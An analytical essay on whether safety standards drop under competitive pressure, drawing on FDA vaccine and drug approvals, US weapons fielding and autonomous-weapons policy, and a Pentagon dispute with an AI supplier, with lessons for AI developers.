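The FDA held its bar. The final threats came after it had made its decision, so they may have changed the hour of the announcement but not the evidence behind it. Britain had decided nine days sooner using data from the same trial, which added to the pressure on the FDA to finish its review. The FDA still kept the two-month requirement and the advisers' meeting. Most of the recorded pressure came from the American election and the British decision, and there is little sign that Sputnik V itself tempted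 the FDA to hurry.

Holding the bar probably led to some deaths that an earlier authorisation would have prevented, even though the first doses were scarce. Covid-19 killed more than a thousand Americans a day on average that November. But Hahn thought that weakening the rule would further reduce public confidence in the vaccines, which could also have led to deaths.

### Why people could believe the vaccine makers

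The pledge itself was a weak signal, because a company with a poor vaccine could have signed it just as easily. Only three companies had started a Phase 3 trial in the United States when the nine chief executives signed, so most of them gave up nothing by promising to wait for results they would not have for months.

The FDA made the promise believable. A company that applied too early could expect a refusal, so it had little to gain by breaking the promise. The agency also kept out less cautious rivals, since Sputnik V could not take American customers without its permission.

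Haste also put customers off. Polls showed growing distrust of the first vaccines, and a vaccine that people refuse to take is worth little to its maker. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told Kaplan and colleagues that few people in the industry would want to look as if they were working to the president's timetable. The companies also sold other medicines, so a scandal over one vaccine could have damaged the rest of their business. In the two-developer model, these effects of rushing correspond to a lower *v*.

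Second place was also worth a lot, because no company could make enough doses for the world and governments had ordered several vaccines in advance. This high *W* meant that a company could let a rival go first without losing most of its reward. The wait was short, and outsiders could easily check whether a company had applied for approval before its trial produced results.

AI companies have few of these advantages. No American regulator has to approve a new model before its release, so a company that lowers its bar can start selling immediately. Customers can't easily tell how likely a model is to cause a disaster, and they may not be the people a disaster would harm. Some developers also expect second place to be worth very little. If nine AI companies signed a similar pledge, each would decide for itself whether its evidence was good enough.

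## What happened to the bar for weapons when rivals fielded theirs sooner?

The United States has put weapons into service before it finished testing them, both with and without a rival close behind. In 2026 its leaders argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfect AI, citing competition with other countries. They have not published an acceptable failure rate, so it is hard to tell how far the bar has moved. The department that wants a weapon also decides when it is ready, so no outside regulator can keep the bar from dropping the way the FDA did for the vaccine makers.

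### Fielding first and testing later

In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would field a defence against long-range missiles within two years. The main worry was North Korea, which had sent a multi-stage rocket over Japan in 1998. Crews installed the first interceptor in a silo in Alaska in July 2004, although the Pentagon's own test director had reported that it was unclear what the system could do. In tests that December and the following February, the interceptor failed to launch. The version in the silos first hit a target in September 2006.

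The Pentagon then installed an improved kill vehicle, the part that steers itself into the incoming warhead, again before flight-testing it. Both tests in 2010 failed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2012 that the cost of demonstrating this version had grown from $236 million to about $1 billion.

Supporters argued that some defence was better than none and that engineers could improve the system once it was in place. When North Korea prepared to launch a long-range missile in 2006, the United States could put the system on alert. Slightly more than half of its intercept tests since 1999 have succeeded. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting and the misses are independent, firing four at one missile gives a 96% chance of stopping it, but if all four share a flaw, the chance may be no better than 55%.

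A low bar is easier to defend for an interceptor than for most weapons, because one that misses leaves people about as exposed as they would have been without it, unless trust in it leads their leaders to take more risks. But North Korea did not successfully test an intercontinental-range missile until July 2017, so the Pentagon would have had time for more testing, though nobody could have known that in 2002.

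The F-35 fighter is a weaker example of rivalry. The Pentagon ordered the first production aircraft in 2007, months after the first test aircraft flew, and kept building them while testing continued. It did so mainly because its fleet was ageing and it was confident that computer simulation would catch most faults. China's first stealth fighter did not fly until 2011. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, called starting production so early "acquisition malpractice".

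GAO reported in 2013 that correcting faults in F-35s already built or on order would cost about $1.7 billion. The Pentagon's test office later warned that the earliest F-35Bs, the version that lands vertically, might last only 2,100 flight hours instead of the planned 8,000. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft. But starting production early let the Marine Corps declare its first squadron ready for combat in 2015, almost nine years before that approval.

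The Patriot air-defence system had been in service for nearly two decades when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, so the army had not fielded it early in the same sense. But the army did send it to war with a known fault. On 23 March a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

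A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising a missile were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that exercises had already shown that the Patriot had trouble identifying friendly aircraft, but nobody had fixed the problem.

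The threat in this case was Iraqi missiles, which gave crews very little time to decide. Patriots engaged nine of them, and the task force counted all nine as successes. Withdrawing the system until engineers had fixed it would have left troops in Kuwait unprotected. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a one-in-a-million error was likely to kill someone.

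### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can satisfy this by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, contrary to what many people believe, the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a person who chooses each target.

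The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires realistic tests against an enemy that adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or get further input from its operator. Changes to the system can require new tests.

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended and that its designers have minimised the chance and consequences of failure. It does not set a failure probability or any other minimum threshold of risk or reliability, though one senior official must oversee work on such thresholds.

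Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding.

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Selects and attacks targets without further human intervention | Required, unless an exemption below applies |
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | Not required |
| Defends a base, ship or vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles, with an operator supervising | Not required |
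| Uses non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment | Not required |

Under the third row, a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles could probably skip the senior review, but not the testing, even though Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

It is unclear how much effect the review has. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived it for those that did. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons, the Pentagon declined to comment.

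The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon as well as on what it can do. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy keeps a person in charge of choosing targets. The directive requires commanders to get approval before going beyond an exempt use. But if a weapon can already operate fully autonomously, a new instruction might be enough to lower the bar, with no new hardware for outsiders to notice.

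Critics have long considered the directive too permissive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The US government has argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, keeping it out of service also leads to avoidable deaths.

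Congress has required more disclosure from the Pentagon, which must report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. It must also tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it will last, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

### The orders of 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now also calls itself the Department of War, sent military leaders a new AI strategy. In it he declared military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

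In that sentence, Hegseth compared two risks but cited no estimate of how much more capable an enemy would become during a longer test, or of how often imperfectly aligned systems would fail. In the two-developer model, his claim means that delay is harmful enough that the developer should accept a higher probability of failure.

Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove obstacles, alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing. A new board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The department wants to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release and to measure its main AI projects by how quickly they deploy.

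Much of the strategy concerns office software, simulation and planning, where an error such as a faulty contract summary is much less dangerous than a weapon choosing the wrong target. The memo left Directive 3000.09 in force but told officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new approach. Because the directive is departmental policy, not statute, the new board might claim power over parts of it, even though the directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive the senior review.

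President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and wrote that competitors were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

The same order requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and to test it rigorously. It defines *reliability* as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and calls for standard testing methods within 120 days. Trump therefore asked for both faster deployment and dependable systems without saying which should take priority if they conflict.

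The 90-day deadline for the revision was 3 September. The revision was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon finished it on time or what a new version would change. The 2023 revision changed little, and Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw it, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the 2026 revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States might lose access to bases in an allied country after one such incident. An enemy could also cause an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He argued that a lower bar could weaken the United States against the rivals it is trying to outpace.

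### Congress and the new command

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would write the senior review into law, set criteria for testing, and create a record of failures and near misses. Every weapon the draft covers would need a way for an operator to intervene or stop it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

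The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. The full House had passed its bill by 15 October, while the Senate text had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). If the Senate's rules became law, the Pentagon could no longer remove them by rewriting its own directive.

Some members of Congress want limits that would apply even if a system met every reliability threshold. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that people must make certain decisions, including whether to launch nuclear weapons, however well AI might make them. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed barring most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

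Budgets could affect the bar as much as rules do. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would make that office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. With fewer testers, the Pentagon could either wait longer for the same evidence or accept less of it. Accepting less would lower the bar even if the directive stayed the same.

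On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. He presented it as a response to recent advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and said the war in Ukraine had shown the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt" rather than for one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A later memo set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command still needs legislation, and none of these plans sets a reliability standard.

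### Learning in the field

People who believe developers learn faster from early use than from testing cite Ukraine as their main example. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian companies have built drones that can finish an attack alone after a person has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs about 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven.

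In 2023 the developer of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that the drone had carried out attacks without a human operator, though only on a small scale.

To see when learning in the field is worthwhile, suppose a weapon fails in 20% of its uses and its makers want to reach 5%. If testing removes risk at the rate used in the two-developer model ($k=0.5$), reaching 5% takes 2.8 years. If use in battle removes risk four times as fast ($k=2$), it takes about eight months. At 100 uses a month, the army would have about 90 failures during those eight months, but would reach the 5% level 25 months sooner.

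An army that gains two extra years of a better weapon loses very little if each failure is a cheap drone that hits an empty field, but the harm is appalling if each failure is an attack on friendly troops or a bus. The reported improvement in Ukraine concerns drones reaching their targets. It does not measure how often an autonomous drone picks the wrong target, which is the failure that most worries critics of such weapons.

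Ukraine is also in a different position from the United States. A country under attack loses lives every day it delays, and it may lose the war before a better weapon is ready. An army at peace can more easily wait for test results, and it has fewer chances to learn from combat. It could still copy Ukraine's habit of passing soldiers' feedback to engineers within days, while keeping a stricter bar for weapons that choose their own targets.

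### Are rivals' bars really lower?

Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced in June 2025 that Russia was using a drone called the V2U, which searches for and selects targets with AI. The agency examined the drone's parts and found an American Nvidia computer module on a Chinese-made board. This is good evidence that Russia has fielded a drone built for autonomous attacks, but weaker evidence of how reliable Russia requires such a drone to be before fielding it. Nobody can learn from the parts how often the V2U makes mistakes, what tests it passed or what limits commanders place on it. The agency may also be biased, because Ukraine is at war with Russia.

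The evidence on China is thinner still. In 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they defined these so narrowly that the ban would not cover many weapons. Sam Bresnick of the research centre CSET studied dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and found in 2024 that many doubted whether military AI was trustworthy enough. Their doubts don't establish what the Chinese army would deploy.

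The White House's claim that competitors have "little regard" for oversight may therefore be right about Russia, but the memorandum contains no evidence for it and doesn't name the competitors. Each side has reasons to expect the worst of the other. Armies keep their test results secret and publicize their successes, and an army that wants fewer restrictions benefits from describing its rival as reckless.

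A mistaken belief about a rival's progress can have the same effect as a correct one, as American fears of a Soviet missile lead did in the late 1950s. An army that expects its rival to deploy early has a reason to lower its own bar, and the rival may then take that decision as proof that it should hurry too. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have said the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors did. Russian or Chinese officials could use the same argument to justify developing their own in response to the United States.

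### A supplier with a higher bar than its customer

In February 2026, the Pentagon's pressure for fewer restrictions led to an open dispute with Anthropic. The company was one of four that had won contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, and by its own account its model Claude was the department's most widely used frontier model. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to change some of its usage rules but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

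Anthropic's objection to the weapons was about reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. Better technology could meet this bar, though Anthropic did not say what failure rate would be low enough.

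The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in AI weapons that operated without human involvement, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. A commander who depends on a model in combat can't risk its supplier objecting halfway through. According to the radio station WCBM, a senior defence official told Reuters that strict contract limits could "threaten military missions" and that the Pentagon needed flexible access to AI to keep up with China and Russia.

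Both arguments have some merit. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than its customer does, and it may be the only one with enough evidence to judge whether the model is ready. But the supplier can't see classified plans and tests, and voters can't remove its managers. The dispute was also partly hypothetical, since the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

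On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to label the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defence contractors from working with it. He allowed up to six months to phase out its products.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make certain other high-stakes decisions automatically. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, and would keep control of its safeguards. On paper, its bar for weapons looked much like that of Anthropic, the supplier it replaced.

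The contract wording OpenAI published was more permissive than that summary. It allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes and barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 doesn't generally require a human to approve each attack, so this clause alone might exclude very little. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so later revisions could not loosen its limits. It also said that running the models in the cloud would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons.

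Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March. A federal court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case, which left Anthropic shut out of defence work. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

As the replacement argument would predict, the Pentagon still got an advanced model after Anthropic refused. The refusal may have influenced the terms, though, because OpenAI had to explain publicly how its limits compared with Anthropic's. The punishment of Anthropic gave other suppliers a reason to keep quiet about their own doubts. In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against the new policy, and to ensure that no company could switch off an AI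 system the military depended on.

### How much does rivalry explain?

Rivalry helps explain the urgency. Hegseth and Trump both cited competition with adversaries to justify their orders. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as reasons for its spending plans. The committee also cites small munitions stocks and slow procurement, which the Pentagon would want to fix even if no rival had fielded an autonomous weapon.

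The timing suggests that rivalry alone was not enough to change the bar. When the Pentagon revised its directive in January 2023, Russia had been fighting in Ukraine for almost a year and the United States already treated China as its main military competitor, yet the revision kept the bar roughly where it was. By 2026, a new administration that distrusted its predecessors' rules had taken office, but drones and AI models had also improved greatly, so politics can't fully explain the change either.

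In his memo, Hegseth tells the armed forces to build on an existing lead, so a losing side's incentive to gamble doesn't apply. A country in the lead may still hurry because it believes a rival is close, but neither the January memo nor the June memorandum identifies a foreign weapon that the United States must match or a test that it no longer has time to finish.

Rivalry explains the Anthropic dispute least well. The Pentagon said it did not want the kind of weapon that Anthropic refused to support, so the refusal was not delaying a known response to Russia or China. The dispute was mostly about who should control the technology. In his January memo, Hegseth had already asked for contracts without usage limits, and in the same passage he attacked "utopian idealism" and diversity programmes.

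The waiver notices that Congress now receives could provide better evidence. If the Pentagon starts skipping senior reviews because an enemy has fielded a particular weapon, it should name that threat in its stated reasons. Notices that mostly cite missed deadlines or a shortage of testers would suggest that rivalry is more a justification for skipping reviews than the cause.

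## What happened when medicine regulators with different bars competed?

When other countries approved medicines sooner, the American regulator, the FDA, responded mainly by speeding up its reviews. Researchers disagree about whether this let more dangerous drugs through. Competition puts more pressure on the rules for early human trials than on the rules for approval, because a company can move a trial abroad but can't sell to Americans without the FDA's permission. Rules have tightened most after medical disasters.

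Regulators compete even though they don't sell medicines. Countries whose rules allow quick decisions attract clinical trials and the investment and research jobs that come with them. Agencies that depend on fees need companies to apply to them, and politicians want credit for giving patients early access to a cure.

A quick regulator can also make a slow one look bad. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, cite researchers who argue that regulators are cautious because approving a dangerous drug damages their reputation, while delaying a good one is much less noticeable. Once another country approves the drug, patients at home can see the delay. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, notes that American patients and companies then press the FDA harder to approve it too.

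In other respects, regulators should find it easier than developers to maintain their standards. The first country to approve a drug doesn't take patients away from the second, which can approve it later and learn from the first country's experience, so the second-place value is high. A bad drug mainly harms the countries that approved it, so it is not a shared disaster. The comparison is also unreliable because companies choose where to apply first, so a drug can arrive late in a country whose regulator is neither slow nor strict.

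### The drug lag

The United States raised its bar in 1962 because of thalidomide, a sedative that, according to the Harvard Gazette, led to the births of thousands of deformed babies. Most were born in other countries. The FDA had not approved the drug, because its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety, but Congress tightened the law anyway.

According to *Deadly Overcaution*, a critique from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, applications had previously succeeded automatically unless the FDA rejected them. The new law required the FDA to find a drug both safe and effective before its maker could sell it. Companies also needed the FDA's clearance before testing a new drug on people.

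New drugs then tended to reach Americans later than Europeans, and critics called the delay the *drug lag*. *Rx*, a 1979 Cato Institute article, criticized the United States for being the 41st country to approve lithium carbonate for mania, the 51st to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to approve the antibacterial drug co-trimoxazole. Olson (2009), in *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches*, cites a comparison for 1977 to 1987 in which Britain introduced new drugs 27.7 months before the United States. The gap was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 2.9 years for cancer drugs.

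Part of the delay came from the FDA's review, which took an average of about 31 months in the 1980s and early 1990s. A drug that could earn $1 billion a year would lose about $2.6 billion in patent-protected sales during a review that long.

American patients gained something from waiting longer for new drugs. Abraham and Davis, cited in Olson (2013), found that the FDA had delayed or kept out risky drugs that Britain let onto the market. But Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, weighed the benefits of new drugs against their side effects and concluded that Britain had gained on balance from its more permissive policy.

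### Paying for faster reviews

Pressure from American patients changed the FDA more than pressure from foreign regulators did. During the AIDS crisis, activists campaigned for earlier access to new drugs, and the FDA created faster routes for them. Other patient groups and drug companies then wanted the same for every disease.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and the FDA uses the money to hire more staff. In return, the agency promised to act on 90% of applications for the most important drugs within six months and on 90% of the rest within 12 months. A 1997 law shortened the 12-month deadline to 10 months.

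Grabowski and Wang cite an estimate that the average review time fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002, and that the law caused about two-thirds of the drop. Olson reports that the number of drugs launched first in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while the number launched first in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. She estimates that faster reviews made a first launch in the United States 14% more likely, and that other changes connected with the law had a larger effect.

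A strict regulator can therefore catch up with a faster one without lowering its bar. In the two-developer model, hiring reviewers is like increasing *k*, because the same checks take less time. A deadline is riskier, since it can force a decision before reviewers have finished. The FDA also had a strong reason to meet its deadlines, because missing them could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012).

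### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues tested whether the FDA made worse decisions as a deadline approached. They first showed that the deadlines changed its behaviour. An important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and approvals fell after the deadline. For other drugs, approvals peaked in month 12, and the peak moved to month 10 when the deadline moved to that month.

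They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later needing a new black-box warning, the most serious kind of safety label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn by their makers for safety reasons. These figures account for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience.

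Drugs that take until the deadline may be the harder cases, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule this out. The numbers are also small enough that a few errors matter. The FDA found mistakes in an earlier study by Carpenter's team, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results. Severe safety problems affected 15% of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline (about 13) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too.

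In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli raised the same objection to the 2012 paper. They reported clear errors in its data and omitted factors that could explain its result. After correcting the data and making more adjustments, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the result.

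Grabowski and Wang asked whether shorter reviews led to more harm overall. They studied 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002 and counted the serious reactions reported to the FDA in each drug's first few years on sale. After adjusting for sales, the type of drug and the kind of patient, they found no link between the length of a drug's review and the number of serious reactions reported.

Both findings could be correct. A review with enough staff can be quick and thorough, but Carpenter and colleagues suspect that harm arises from a rush in the last few weeks before a deadline, which may leave too little time to discuss a drug's risks and word its warnings. They note that the FDA began to apply its deadlines less rigidly in 2008. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that other methods might balance speed and rigour better, though the team was not arguing for abolishing the deadlines.

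### What waiting costs, and what it teaches

Faster approval also saves lives. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access under the user-fee law gave patients 180,000 to 310,000 more years of life. They put the years lost to unsafe drugs at no more than 56,000, so by their figures the benefit was at least three times the harm.

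These estimates are rough. The researchers first valued the benefits in money and then converted them into years of life. Olson (2013) criticises this kind of calculation because insured patients don't pay the full price of a drug, so their purchases are a poor guide to what the drug is worth to them. The estimate of harm counts only drugs withdrawn for safety reasons, not those that stayed on sale with new warnings. Philipson and Sun put the gain from faster reviews at $18–31 billion and the cost in safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion, so at the least favourable ends of both ranges the gain barely exceeds the cost.

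A regulator that waits can learn from patients in other countries. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case. If another country approves the drug and 100,000 people take it in the first year, about ten will have liver failure. A regulator that has waited may hear about those cases before deciding.

Grabowski and Wang found evidence of this effect. When a drug had been on sale abroad for 12 months before its American launch, the FDA received about 20 fewer reports of serious reactions to it each year, compared with an average of about 60 for all drugs. The reports are voluntary, so they miss many cases. As more drugs launched first in the United States, American regulators lost some of this advantage. The safety information also comes from harm to patients in the first country, and nobody would get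 it if every regulator waited for another to go first.

Olson's 2013 study of drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004 also found that drugs used longer abroad had fewer serious reactions in the United States. But drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than those launched first abroad, even though they had no foreign track record. Olson suggests that companies may have taken their strongest applications to the FDA first. The pattern held for both novel and less novel drugs, so a tendency to launch more familiar kinds of drug first in America does not fully explain it. If she is right, patients in a strict country may run less risk from getting drugs first than the figures on foreign experience imply, because companies with weak evidence start elsewhere.

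### When companies can choose their regulator

Regulators compete most directly when approval from any one of them gives access to the same market. Since 1995, companies have been able to choose one national agency in the European Union to assess a drug, then ask other member states to recognise its decision. That agency earns fees for the assessment.

The sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis interviewed regulators and company staff about this system in the 1990s. They found that national agencies competed for applications by offering faster reviews, and warned that this speed could harm public health. The interviews are good evidence that agencies felt this pressure, but they can't show that more dangerous drugs reached patients as a result. Other member states could also object to an agency's decision. Today the European Medicines Agency (EMA) handles most innovative drugs centrally,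 so companies have less choice over which agency reviews their drugs.

Manufacturers have more choice with medical devices. In the European Union, private firms called *notified bodies* check higher-risk devices before they go on sale, and manufacturers choose and pay the firm. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which one of these firms described itself as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer" and treated clinical data as commercially sensitive.

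European patients often got devices years before Americans did. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 heart and blood vessel devices newly approved in Europe and found that European approval came three to seven years before American approval. Only seven of the 27 had American approval.

In 2016, Thomas Hwang and colleagues published a study that followed 309 new devices for the heart, bones and nervous system, all approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls affected 27% of those approved first in Europe and 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for other differences between the devices, the researchers found that the rate was 2.9 times as high for those approved first in Europe.

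Looser European checks could explain this gap, but so could manufacturers' choices, as with the drugs in Olson's study. A company with weak evidence had good reason to start in Europe. Better data might settle the question, but they have been hard to get. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier research, reports that researchers asked the makers of 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain between 2006 and 2010 for information such as the clinical evidence behind each approval, but only four manufacturers supplied it.

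Europe raised its bar for devices after scandals over metal hip joints that failed early and French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. A 2017 law required stronger clinical evidence for high-risk devices and stricter supervision of notified bodies. The law took effect in 2021, but notified bodies could not recheck existing devices fast enough. In 2023, the European Union postponed the deadlines for those devices to 2027 and 2028 to prevent shortages. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the law, partly to make the industry more competitive.

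The European device law and the American drug law of 1962 both followed harm that everyone could see, and pressure to relax both laws grew as the downsides of delay became more obvious. Competition with other countries added to that pressure but did little to bring about the laws themselves.

### Japan's conditional approvals

In November 2014, Japan set a lower initial bar for regenerative medicines, which use living cells or genes to repair the body. A company can sell such a product for up to seven years if it appears safe and is likely to work, but must prove within that time that it works. HeartSheet, a patch of muscle cells for failing hearts, was one of the first products and won conditional approval in 2015 after a trial with seven patients. In 2024, a panel advising the health ministry found that later data had not confirmed that it worked, and the product came off the market.

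Supporters of faster approval in the United States cited Japan as a model. In 2016, senators introduced the REGROW Act, which would have let companies sell some cell therapies for up to five years before completing large trials. Critics objected that patients would pay for unproven treatments, and the bill failed. That December, Congress did pass the 21st Century Cures Act, which gave promising regenerative therapies more help from the FDA and access to faster review routes but kept the legal standard for approval. In 1992, too, Congress had responded to a faster country by speeding up the process.

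### Who is fastest now?

The drug lag has reversed since the 1980s. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* (Papanicolas and colleagues, 2026) tracked 241 drugs that the FDA or EMA approved between 2014 and 2018. The table gives the study's medians, as Craven (2026) reports them. The first column measures time from the company's first application to any of the five regulators.

| Regulator | Delay before the company applied | Length of review |
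|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 months | 9.6 months |
| European Union | 0.6 months | 14.1 months |
| Canada | 7.9 months | 11.4 months |
| Japan | 9.6 months | 9.2 months |
| Australia | 18.5 months | 11.6 months |

Japan reviewed drugs slightly faster than the United States but received them much later. Companies applied to the FDA first for 70% of the drugs. Papanicolas and colleagues conclude that differences in availability came more from when companies applied than from how long regulators took. Companies have good reasons to apply first in the United States regardless of the FDA's bar, because the market is large and they can set their own launch prices. The American lead was also smaller for drugs that offered patients at least a moderate benefit over existing treatments.

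A study by the consultancy CRA, published by a German drug-industry association, counted 526 medicines that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2025. The European regulator, the EMA, had not approved 37% of them, mainly because companies had not applied.

Official review targets are a poor guide to how long approval takes. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* gives the standard target as 210 days in the European Union and 10 months in the United States. But the European target excludes the time a company spends answering the regulator's questions. Stockholm School of Economics' *With regulatory reforms, the EU can lead in global medicine innovation* puts the average time to approval at 453 days in the European Union, 333 in the United States and 322 in Japan.

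Europeans now make the complaint that Americans made in the 1970s. When the European Commission proposed new drug laws in April 2023, it said they would boost the industry's "competitiveness and attractiveness", according to Citeline's *EU Pharma Reform Proposes Cuts In Regulatory Protections*. The package included faster approvals. The industry's European trade group also wants regulators to clear clinical trials sooner, according to RAPS's *EFPIA pushes for shorter trial approval times in EU Biotech Act*.

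### The race for the first human trials

On 22 June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, announced a plan to bring early clinical trials back to the United States. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) names China and Australia as faster competitors. It reports that in 2021 China overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials, which are usually a drug's first tests in people.

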